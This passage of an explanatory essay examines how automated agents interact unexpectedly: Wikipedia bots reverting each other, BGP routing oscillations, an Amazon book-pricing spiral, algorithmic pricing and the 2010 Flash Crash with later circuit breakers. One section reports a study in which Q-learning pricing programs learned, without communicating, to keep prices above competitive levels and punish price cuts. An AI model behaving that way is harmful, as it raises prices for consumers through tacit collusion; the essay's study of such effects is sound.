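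RussBot's developer, who was watching the bot closely, noticed the redirect, removed it, and suggested that Cydebot's developer add a check for this situation. Geiger and Halfaker seem to have found the case hard to classify, since they first describe it among the reverts that are not conflict and later count it as a fight.

The most intense exchange came from a bug. Cyberbot II was supposed to find references with dead links and add links to saved copies in the Internet Archive. In July 2016 it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the missing part. This brought back the dead link, so Cyberbot II tried to fix it again. The two bots reverted each other 41 times in four days on the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, and 396 times across 15 pages.

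Throughout this, Cyberbot II labelled its edits as rescuing a source. After several editors complained, its developer switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted it and posted an explanation. The developers of the two bots agreed completely about what should happen to references. AnomieBOT was working properly, but each time it repaired the damage, Cyberbot II could cause it again.

### Who answers for a bot

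Halfaker and colleagues quote Yasseri telling reporters that the main reason for bot conflicts is a "lack of central supervision of bots". English Wikipedia has had a committee to supervise bots, in some form, since 2004. This committee, the Bot Approvals Group, consists of volunteers, not all of whom write bots. A developer must describe a specific task and get the group's approval before a bot may edit articles. Anyone can object before or after approval, and a developer who doesn't respond to objections can lose permission to run the bot. Any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. Several other large editions have similar groups, and a stricter global process covers editions too small to have their own.

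Approval can still miss a clash, since nothing in FrescoBot's sensible plan for shortening links would have made a reviewer think of Mathbot. In the cases above, somebody noticed the clash and contacted a developer. Geiger and Halfaker report that every conflict they examined had already been found and resolved by Wikipedia's editors. This suggests that the system works well, but conflicts that editors had discussed or mentioned in an edit summary were also easier for the researchers to find.

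This is also why they argue that researchers should study a bot together with the person who runs it. Many bots are named after their developers, as with Cydebot, run by Cyde, and Addbot, run by Shoreland under the username Addshore. The developer applies for permission, answers complaints, fixes bugs and negotiates with other developers. Someone who looks only at the programs will see two bots endlessly undoing each other's edits and miss that one message to a developer might stop them.

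The argument explains how conflicts end well, but is less good at explaining how they begin. The developers of AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II had no disagreement, yet their programs reverted each other 396 times. Explaining those reverts requires looking at the code and at how each bot's edit affected the other's next edit. The dispute over Mathbot's lists, by contrast, is hard to understand without considering the people involved.

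A small follow-up shows how much a bot can depend on its maintainer. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, by Newcomb and Mangane, describes a 2021 student project that examined four English Wikipedia bots over three weeks in January 2019. The project found no evidence of conflict between bots, but it did find some malfunctions. Cyberbot I once reported an impossible drop in an editor's edit count, and RonBot was filing footballers under "no declared position" when their articles already gave one. Editors complained about RonBot, and within two or three days its operator seemed to be working on repairs. After he died, Wikipedia retired the bot. The project is weak evidence that bots don't conflict, because it counted only reverts made within 24 hours, and the typical bot-bot revert in Geiger and Halfaker's data took two months.

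Halfaker worked on the paper as part of his job at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Geiger had been an intern and a consultant there. The Foundation did not fund the study directly. Both researchers had been volunteer editors for more than ten years and had helped to build bots. This experience gave them the knowledge to interpret obscure edit summaries, and perhaps also a reason to think well of Wikipedia's rules. They describe these ties in the paper, and they published their code, data and samples, so readers can check the classifications.

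The approval rule is still in force in 2026, but fewer people can now stop a faulty bot. English Wikipedia had about 1,250 administrators when Geiger and Halfaker wrote, and has a little over 800 today. The newest restrictions apply to human editors, who since March 2026 may not use language models to generate or rewrite articles, except to copyedit their own text or translate from another language edition.

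### What the first study's authors wrote later

Two of the first study's four authors, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, have since accepted the main finding of the re-analysis. In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on people and machines, they and their colleagues cite the re-analysis and write that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict" and are either routine, productive maintenance or a reflection of conflicts between the bots' owners. They still maintain that bots are more likely than people to revert each other back and forth over long periods, which the re-analysis doesn't dispute.

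Yasseri's later writing is closer to the original account. His December 2024 chapter repeats that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without human editors noticing or stepping in, and it doesn't cite the re-analysis. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, again give Wikipedia's bots as an example of software agents that develop "persistent conflicts". Mathbot and FrescoBot fit that description, since their exchange lasted two and a half years and went unnoticed for most of that time, but it was not typical of reverts between bots.

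The 2017 study correctly found that well-meant bots with simple rules can undo each other's work for years, although its method could not show which bots were doing so. It overstated how common these fights were, and the real ones do not support its claim that bots interact as unpredictably as people. Anyone who read the rules of Mathbot and FrescoBot side by side could have predicted what they would do to each other's links. Predicting the fight between RussBot and Cydebot would also have required knowing that an administrator had left a redirect in place. Only the fight between AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II would have been hard to foresee, because it depended on a bug that Cyberbot II's own developer didn't know about.

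## Internet routing: local rules that never settle

Routing between internet networks is harder to predict than the clash between Mathbot and FrescoBot, because even someone who knows every rule can struggle to work out the rules' combined effect.

### How networks choose paths

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems, which belong to organisations such as internet providers, companies and universities. Data often crosses several of these networks, and their routers find the paths using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The routers are agents that read announcements from neighbouring networks and change their own routes in response.

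A network announces its addresses to its neighbours, which add themselves to the path and may pass the announcement on. A router discards any path that already contains its own network and picks one of the rest. *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001) explains that the router first compares the paths' local preference, a score set by its operator. It compares path lengths only if the scores are equal, so an operator can choose a longer path because it is cheaper or faster. The router then announces its choice, which may change what its neighbours choose.

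This process does not always settle, although engineers once widely believed that it did. *Persistent Route Oscillations in Inter-Domain Routing* (2000) showed that some combinations of policies make networks repeat the same sequence of routes forever, even in very simple layouts.

### Three networks with no stable choice

In *An Analysis of BGP Convergence Properties*, Griffin and Wilfong reduced the problem to three networks around one destination, an arrangement they named the "bad gadget". Three networks are enough, although Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002) use a version with a fourth network in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*.

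Call the destination 0 and the networks 1, 2 and 3. Each has a direct link to 0 and to the other two. Network 1 prefers the path 1-2-0, network 2 prefers 2-3-0, and network 3 prefers 3-1-0. Each ranks its direct link second. The path 1-2-0 exists only while network 2 uses its direct link, and the same goes for the other two detours. In a stable arrangement, each network would therefore take its detour exactly when the next network uses its direct link. There are two cases:

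- Suppose network 1 uses its direct link. Then 3 goes through 1. Since 3 is not using its direct link, 2 has no detour and uses its own direct link. But then 1 would rather go through 2.
- Suppose network 1 goes through 2. Then 2 must be using its direct link, which it does only if 3 is going through 1. But 1 is not using its direct link, so 3 has no such path.

Neither case works, so the routers keep switching. If they update one at a time, a run might go like this:

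| Step | Change | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | All use direct links | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 1 | Network 1 takes its detour | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |
| 2 | Network 2 takes its detour | 1-2-0, now out of date | 2-3-0 | 3-0 |
| 3 | Network 1 goes back to its direct link | 1-0 | 2-3-0 | 3-0 |
| 4 | Network 3 takes its detour | 1-0 | 2-3-0, now out of date | 3-1-0 |
| 5 | Network 2 goes back to its direct link | 1-0 | 2-0 | 3-1-0 |
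| 6 | Network 1 takes its detour | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-1-0, now out of date |
| 7 | Network 3 goes back to its direct link | 1-2-0 | 2-0 | 3-0 |

Step 7 returns the networks to their state after step 1, and the cycle repeats. Data still reaches the destination in this run, but its path keeps changing. If all three networks took their detours at the same moment, network 1 would send data to network 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, and none of it would arrive until they switched again.

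These rules are opposed, like those of the heater and the cooler, but no two of the networks conflict on their own. If network 3 disappears, network 2 uses its direct link, network 1 goes through 2, and the routes stop changing. An engineer who tested every pair would find no fault. Adding a fourth network to the ring would also fix the problem, because every second network could then use its direct link.

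### Deciding whether a stable choice exists

Griffin and colleagues call the general version the stable paths problem. Each network *u* has a set of permitted paths to the destination, Pᵘ, and a ranking of them. An assignment π gives each network one path, π(*u*), or none. The paths open to *u* are those its neighbours have, with *u* added at the front:

choices(*u*) = { (*u v*)π(*v*) : *v* is a neighbour of *u* } ∩ Pᵘ

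The assignment is a solution if every network has the highest-ranked path among its choices, or no path if it has no choices. In a solution, no network would switch paths given what its neighbours are doing, but the result may not be good for the networks as a whole.

Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding out whether one exists would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a routing problem. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and clauses that each list three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Each variable is represented by two networks that each prefer to go through the other. This pair has exactly two stable states, which stand for true and false. For each clause, they attach a bad gadget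 that can settle only if at least one of the clause's conditions holds. The routing problem therefore has a solution exactly when the puzzle does.

NP-completeness describes how the work can grow in the worst case, so a small group of networks isn't necessarily hard to analyse. Griffin and Wilfong describe a brute-force method that tries every tree of paths leading to the destination. The bad gadget has only 16 such trees. If every network had two possible paths, 30 networks would have about a billion combinations, which a computer can search, but 300 would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A cleverer method might still work quickly on the rankings that operators really use, though NP-completeness gives a strong reason to doubt that any method is quick on every possible set of rankings.

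In practice, secrecy may be the bigger obstacle. Griffin and colleagues point out that operators don't widely share their routing policies and that the published ones are often incomplete.

A system may fail to settle even when a solution exists. Two networks that each prefer to go through the other can keep switching routes if they always act at the same moment, although they settle as soon as one acts alone. Another of Griffin and colleagues' examples, the "naughty gadget", has exactly one solution but can oscillate for an arbitrarily long time before reaching it. They left open how hard it is to decide whether a system is sure to settle. *On incremental deployability* (2018) credits Fabrikant and Papadimitriou with a 2008 proof that a closely related question is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe to be harder still.

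A fault can also stay hidden until a link fails. Griffin and Wilfong imagine three networks that all reach a popular website through a fast fourth network. Their backup preferences happen to form a bad gadget, partly because one network's administrators never updated its preferences after an upgrade. Routing is stable until the fourth network loses its link to the website, and then the three networks never settle on backup paths.

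### Rankings that always settle

Griffin and colleagues found a common pattern behind these failures, which they call a dispute wheel. Each network in a ring has its own path to the destination. But it ranks at least as highly a path that goes to the next network in the ring and then follows that network's path. In their simplified model of BGP, a system without a dispute wheel has exactly one solution, always reaches it, and still settles after any links fail. Some systems with a dispute wheel also settle, so finding one shows only that a system may fail to settle.

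Choosing the shortest path rules out dispute wheels. Write c₁₂ for the length of the link between networks 1 and 2, and so on. For the bad gadget's preferences to follow from length, each detour would have to be no longer than the direct link:

c₁₂ + c₂₀ ≤ c₁₀

c₂₃ + c₃₀ ≤ c₂₀

c₃₁ + c₁₀ ≤ c₃₀

Adding these inequalities and cancelling terms leaves c₁₂ + c₂₃ + c₃₁ ≤ 0, which is impossible if the links have positive lengths. But operators who always chose the shortest path could no longer choose routes by price.

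Gao and Rexford leave operators more freedom by using the contracts between networks. A customer pays a provider to connect it to the rest of the internet, while two peers carry traffic between their respective customers free of charge. Routing settles if the networks meet three conditions:

1. A network may announce any of its routes to its customers, but announces only its own addresses and its customers' routes to its providers and peers.
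2. No network is its own provider through a chain of others, as would happen if A bought from B, B from C and C from A.
3. Every network ranks routes through its customers above routes through its providers or peers.

The proof finds an order in which each network can choose its route once and never change it. The order starts at the destination and goes up from customers to providers. A network that has a route through a customer picks one of those, so its choice depends only on customers that have already settled. The order then goes back down, from providers to customers, through the remaining networks, which must use a provider or a peer. Their providers have already settled, and their peers announce only customer routes, which settled on the way up. Every choice therefore depends only on earlier ones. Real routers don't update in this order, but as long as they all keep updating, each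 settles once those before it have.

The bad gadget cannot meet these conditions. If the destination is a customer of all three networks, network 1 may prefer the path through 2 only if 2 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, 3 must be a customer of 2, and 1 a customer of 3. This circle of customers breaks the second condition.

Operators have a financial reason to follow the third condition, since they don't pay customers to carry traffic, and they can follow it without revealing the rest of their policies. The second condition concerns the whole internet, but it mostly holds anyway because regional networks buy service from national ones and hardly ever sell it to them. Gao and Rexford suggest a registry that records only who buys from whom, which a computer could quickly check for cycles.

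Routing that eventually settles can still change many times before it does. *There's something about MRAI* notes that under these conditions the number of rounds of updates grows at most in proportion to the size of the system, but the number of route changes can grow exponentially.

### Oscillation on the real internet

The early papers report no confirmed case of conflicting policies causing separate networks to oscillate forever. Griffin and Wilfong knew of none in 1999. Gao and Rexford wrote two years later that ordinary commercial practice might explain why it had not happened. *On incremental deployability* also credits common practice with keeping routing mostly stable, but says in passing that people have observed such oscillations.

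The evidence from inside single networks is much better. *Route Oscillations in I-BGP with Route Reflection*, by Basu, Ong and colleagues, traces the first report to a notice from the router maker Cisco about customers whose routers never settled. Large networks often rely on a few routers, called route reflectors, to pass routes to the others, and each reflector passes on only its best route. The trouble came from a number that a neighbouring network attaches to its routes to show which link it prefers for incoming traffic. Routers compare these numbers only between routes through the same neighbour, so a new route can change which of two other routes a router prefers.

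Suppose reflector A has routes *r*₁ and *r*₂, and reflector B has *r*₃. Routes *r*₂ and *r*₃ come through the same neighbour, which prefers *r*₃. A starts with *r*₂ because its exit is nearer than that of *r*₁. When B announces *r*₃, A has to rule out *r*₂ and switches to *r*₁. The exit for *r*₁ is also nearer to B than that of *r*₃, so B switches to *r*₁ and withdraws *r*₃. With *r*₃ withdrawn, A returns to *r*₂ and withdraws *r*₁. B then goes back to *r*₃, and the cycle repeats.

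One organisation controlled all the routers in such a network and could read all their settings, so secrecy between companies did not cause the problem. In *BGP Persistent Route Oscillation Condition*, McPherson (2002) describes the problem as inherent in BGP, because policies that operators define locally may conflict globally.

Temporary oscillation between networks was common around the same time. *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* reports a two-year study of several hundred thousand routing faults, some of which the researchers injected. After a fault, the internet could take tens of minutes to reach a consistent set of routes, and connections failed intermittently in the meantime. Labovitz, Malan and Jahanian link high levels of instability from any cause to lost data and, in extreme cases, to national networks losing their internal connections (*Internet Routing Instability*).

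### Route flap damping

Operators already had a defence against routes that kept changing, or "flapping". With route flap damping, a router adds penalty points to a route each time it changes and ignores the route if the total gets too high. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998) describes the goal as stopping sustained oscillation without slowing recovery for routes that are usually stable.

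*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) lists Cisco's default settings. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points to a route's penalty, and a change of path adds 500. The penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router suppresses the route when the penalty rises above 2,000 and uses it again when the penalty falls below 750. Three withdrawals two minutes apart leave a penalty of 831 + 912 + 1,000 = 2,743 points, which takes 15 × log₂(2,743/750), or about 28 minutes, to fall to 750.

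But Mao and colleagues found that a single withdrawal could also trigger suppression. In their example, networks 1 to 5 all connect to one another, and network X can reach the destination only through 5. Network 1 withdraws its route to the destination. The others still hold older announcements from each other, so they try paths that no longer work, such as 5-2-1. Network 5 announces three of these to X before it withdraws the route. X counts three path changes and one withdrawal, which add up to nearly 2,500 points. When network 1 restores its route, X keeps ignoring the route for at least 15 minutes. Under the settings that a European operators' group recommended, the delay could reach an hour.

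Pei, Massey and Zhang also found that damping worked as intended only when a route flapped persistently. In their simulations, false suppression accounted for just 30% of the delay after a single flap. Routers also started using the route again at different times, and the resulting updates affected the damping at other routers.

Some operators knew about the delays before these studies. *Route Flap Damping* (2002), an engineer's message to a European operators' mailing list, reports severe cases that July. It adds that the group's guidance had described the problem, though less clearly, since early 1998. Mao and colleagues proposed ignoring the kinds of path change that normally follow a withdrawal, which removed the false suppression in every layout they tested.

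Damping wouldn't cure a bad gadget either. Griffin and colleagues write that it would only make the oscillation run in "slow motion", and administrators couldn't distinguish the conflict from a faulty router. They describe an extension to BGP in which each route carries a history of the changes that led to it. A policy conflict produces a cycle in that history. The cycle identifies the networks involved, and routers could then reject the path.

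## Automated sellers and traders: a 23.7-million-dollar book and the Flash Crash

In April 2011, a biologist reloaded a web page for a few days, compared the prices, and worked out how two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. Interactions between routing policies can be harder to diagnose, and an engineer may never find out whether a set of them can settle on stable routes.

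### A book about flies

*The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's classic book on developmental biology, came out in 1992 and later went out of print. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted an extra copy. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones, from $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping. Eisen writes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first took this for a joke. But both sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, had thousands of customer ratings, so he kept checking the page.

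He found that profnath changed its price once a day, to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook changed its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. One round of updates therefore multiplied the price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This is the loop gain, so the price rose about 27% each round. A book that started at $100 would cost about $1,080 after 10 rounds, $18.5 million after 51 and $23.4 million after 52. At one round a day, 52 rounds take about seven and a half weeks.

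The two factors reproduce the prices that Eisen saw almost to the dollar. This table starts from profnath's price on the first day and calculates the rest:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath updates | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook updates | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath updates | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook updates | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

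Eisen recorded the last of these prices as $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds give a figure within $50 of the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93.

Each rule made business sense. Eisen presumes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's insistence on being more expensive is odder. His preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book and relied on its better ratings to attract a customer. If an order came in, it would buy the book from another seller, so it needed to charge well above that seller's price. This is a guess from the prices alone, but it explains a rule that would otherwise leave the book unsold.

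Even a small markup would have made the price spiral, because any markup above about 0.17% would have given a gain above one against a rival that undercut by 0.17%. With a markup of 5%, the price would have taken about 263 rounds to climb from $100 to $23.7 million. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the price would have halved about every 204 rounds. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could also tell their software to stay exactly $1 below a rival. That rule would not have prevented the spiral, because $1 is a tiny fraction of the price once a book costs hundreds of dollars.

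The booksellers' two rules conflicted, like the heater's and the cooler's, because no price above zero satisfies both. But the heater and the cooler held the room near 20 degrees, while the booksellers' rules drove the price further and further from any sensible price.

A maximum price in either program would have stopped the climb, and Eisen remarks that neither seems to have had one. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, again about 1.27 times profnath's. Somebody at profnath had presumably stepped in, while bordeebook's rule was still running. If profnath had typed in a new price and left its rule on, its next price would have been $134.74 and the climb would have started again.

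### Higher prices without an agreement

The spiral did little harm because $23 million was obviously the wrong price for a textbook. A price that is 10% too high is much harder to notice, and economists have since found ways pricing programs could produce such prices without any agreement between sellers.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy drugs at five online retailers. Some could change prices much more often than others and respond automatically to a slower rival. In Brown and MacKay's model, this difference alone can raise prices. A slow seller that expects a fast rival to undercut any price it sets has less reason to cut its price, because doing so wins few customers. The fast seller, with a rule that can be about as simple as profnath's, can then stay just below a price that is higher than ordinary competition would allow.

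Programs that learn their own pricing rules can also arrive at high prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of how well each choice pays off in each situation. They could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again, much as a cartel punishes a member that cheats. Real markets are less orderly, so the experiment shows that such programs can learn this behavior but does not establish that sellers' programs do.

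Some of the best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found no rise in profit margins at stations without a local competitor. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by setting prices better, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the software probably weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer which stations used it from changes in their pricing, and could not read the programs' rules.

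It is debatable whether these higher prices are an unintended consequence. Station owners buy pricing software to earn more, so they have no reason to object when it succeeds. Drivers pay the higher prices but have no control over the software.

### The sell program of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, in what became known as the Flash Crash. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down nearly 1,000 points, but it closed only 348 down. The two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together, and their staff published the results that autumn in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

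The crash started in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000. An investor who owns a lot of shares can sell E-minis as a hedge. If shares fall, the gain on the contracts makes up for some of the loss.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The regulators did not name the company, but MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) notes that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

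The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in the last minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. Such a rule normally protects the seller, because selling a small share of the volume is less likely to overwhelm the buyers. But high volume doesn't necessarily mean that many people want to keep the contracts, since the same contracts can change hands repeatedly.

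The same company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, using both manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

High-frequency trading firms were among the likely first buyers. These firms buy and sell very large numbers of contracts but rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them, so they soon needed to sell again. The regulators and Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, give the following sequence for the E-mini:

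| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| By 2:41 | High-frequency firms have built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The firms sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, and trade nearly 140,000 in all; the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The firms trade over 27,000 contracts, many with each other, and end up holding only about 200 more; the price falls another 1.7% |
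| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers halt trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price stabilises and then starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes |
| 3:08 | The price is almost back to where it was before the fall |

These firms rapidly passed the same contracts back and forth, which the regulators compare to a game of hot potato. Each trade added to the volume that the sell program used to set its pace, so the program sold faster, even though investors who meant to keep the contracts had arguably not yet absorbed the ones it had already sold. By the time of the halt, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

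### A simple model of the 9% rule

A simple model, meant to illustrate and not to reconstruct that afternoon, shows when this kind of rule would make sales grow from minute to minute. Suppose each contract the program sells causes *m* contracts of trading within a minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program sells another 0.09*m* contracts in the next minute. The loop gain is therefore 0.09*m*, which exceeds one when *m* is above about 11.

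If other traders also exchange *V* contracts a minute for their own reasons, the program's sales *s* follow

sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 × (V + m × sₜ)

With *V* at 10,000 and no sales before the start, the program sells 900 contracts in its first minute. What happens next depends on *m*:

| Trading caused by each contract sold (*m*) | Loop gain | Sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | Level off at about 990 | 76 minutes |
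| 5 | 0.45 | Level off at about 1,640 | 47 minutes |
| 12 | 1.08 | Keep growing | 11 minutes |

With a gain of about 0.8, the program would finish in 20 minutes, as the real one did, so the speed of the sale does not prove that the gain was above one.

The trading data do not settle the question either. Kirilenko and colleagues report that trading during the crash and recovery was 14 times the size of the sell program. If *m* was 14, the gain was 1.26. But that value attributes every trade in the market to one seller. The investors whom the researchers class as fundamental sellers, because they ended the day having sold far more than they bought, sold about 239,000 contracts over the same 36 minutes. Dividing total trading by all of those contracts gives an *m* of about 4.4 and a gain of about 0.4.

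The model also leaves out the price, which matters because the program sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the halt, while the price was rising. High volume made the program sell faster, but the price collapsed during its selling only while buyers were scarce.

### Disagreement about the cause

The regulators concluded that an automated sale of this size can set off extreme price movements when markets are under stress, especially if the program ignores prices. They also blamed the way such programs interact with other automated traders.

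CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where E-minis trade, objected the next day. It said the sell program accounted for less than 9% of trading while it ran, and less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. CME also said that the seller's orders were legitimate, that other traders did not know how much the seller planned to sell, and that more than half of its sales took place as the market recovered.

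These figures are compatible with the regulators' account. The program set its pace by the previous minute's volume, so its share would drop below 9% whenever trading was speeding up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, the program would make only about 4.5% of the sales. CME Group also compared the program with all sales, including contracts that high-frequency firms passed back and forth, but the market had to absorb only the net selling by investors who wanted to get rid of contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, these investors sold a little over 80,000 contracts more than they bought. The program sold about 35,000, more than two-fifths of that amount. It was therefore a large part of the pressure on prices, though other investors together sold more.

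Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some people in the trading industry were not convinced by the regulators' account. Its headline suggests that the hot potato may have been "a red herring". Kirilenko and colleagues examined the high-frequency firms in more detail, using records that identified the account behind every trade. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and compared their behaviour on 6 May with their behaviour on the three days before. As prices fell on 6 May, these accounts' holdings responded to prices in almost the same way as on the earlier days. The researchers conclude that the firms did not cause the crash but made it worse.

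In their example of the second part, orders to buy at 1,000.00 remain for only 100 contracts, and the price is about to fall. Fast traders sell 100 contracts to those buyers before anyone else can, and immediately offer to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the price keeps falling, they buy the contracts back there and make a quarter of a point on each, or $1,250 in total. On a calm day, this moves the price a few milliseconds early. In a falling market, it removes the last buyers at each price and makes slower traders more reluctant to keep offering to buy.

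The data support this explanation only partly. On the three earlier days, among sales in which the seller accepted a waiting offer to buy, the 16 accounts made 55% of the last ones before a price drop. Their share fell to 39% on 6 May because other traders were doing more of the same thing. The practice may still have done more damage that day, since there were about as many price drops as on the previous three days combined.

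This study and the official report are also not independent of each other. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the report drew on an early version of their analysis. The trading records are confidential, and the researchers think it unlikely that anyone else will ever check the results.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from west London. US authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) alleges that he used an automated system to do this. Fortune (2015) reported that this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a role in the crash.

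Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. In the civil case, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book on several days, including 6 May 2010, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors asked her not to send him back to jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

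That wording seems about right. Sarao admitted to distorting the market that day, not to causing the crash, and his plea meant no trial tested the claim. The CFTC also accused him of spoofing for most of the period from April 2010 to April 2015. If his orders were enough to cause a crash, there should have been many more crashes. His orders could still have helped cause one in a market already short of buyers.

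Of the identified causes, the sell program probably contributed most to the crash, but it would not have had that effect without an unsettled market and traders who passed its contracts among themselves. The fund company could have foreseen the risk of selling without regard to price, since it had been more careful before. It could hardly have predicted the whole sequence, because it did not have the other firms' programs.

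### Private pauses and shared ones

While E-mini prices were recovering, many individual shares were still collapsing. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares use programs that stop trading when prices move too far, so that a person can check whether something is wrong. Each pause is a sensible precaution, but on 6 May many programs paused at about the same time, and the buy orders they normally placed disappeared.

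Some sell orders then reached "stub quotes", which are offers at absurd prices that a firm posts to meet its duty to always quote a price. Some shares traded for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. But over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

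The five-second halt in the E-mini worked much better because it stopped everyone at once, so nobody could sell while potential buyers were deciding what to do. It can't have had much direct effect on the sell program, since five seconds without trading would reduce a minute's volume by only about a twelfth, and the program kept selling afterwards. The halt probably helped mainly by giving other traders time to place buy orders. The gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that there were still far fewer orders waiting than before. This is only one case, and prices might have turned without the halt.

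Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like this one, followed by an auction that restarts trading at a single price. A committee that advised the regulators agreed that the halt had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

### Circuit breakers since 2010

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts automated activity when a preset limit is crossed. US markets already had one for the whole stock market, but its limits were so wide that the fall on 6 May did not trigger it. Within weeks, the exchanges proposed breakers for individual shares. From June 2010, a trial rule paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share that moved 10% in five minutes. According to the CFTC and SEC report, the SEC extended the trial that September to about a thousand of the largest companies and some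 exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade like a company's).

This rule could act only after a bad trade had moved the price. In 2013 US exchanges began to replace it with "limit up-limit down", which the 2010 report had mentioned as a possible improvement. The new rule sets a moving band around each share's recent price and blocks trades outside it. Trading pauses for five minutes only if the price stays at the edge of the band. The band would normally block a one-cent trade in a $40 share, so no one would have to cancel the trade afterwards.

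On 24 August 2015, US markets opened sharply lower, and the new rule triggered more than 1,200 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this reliably while trading was halted in the fund or in some of the shares it held, and many funds fell well below the value of their holdings. Halting securities one by one can therefore recreate the problem of the private pauses, because traders need to deal in several securities at once.

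Regulators also tightened the market-wide circuit breaker. Since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading restarted in an orderly way each time, but on 12 and 16 March the market closed much lower than it had been at the halt. A pause can bring buyers back after a temporary shortage like that of 6 May 2010, but prices may keep falling if investors still have good reason to sell.

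A badly chosen limit can encourage selling. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Because the limits were close together, investors who saw the first pause had reason to sell before the second limit locked them in. The market closed early on two of the breaker's first four days, and the regulator then suspended the breaker.

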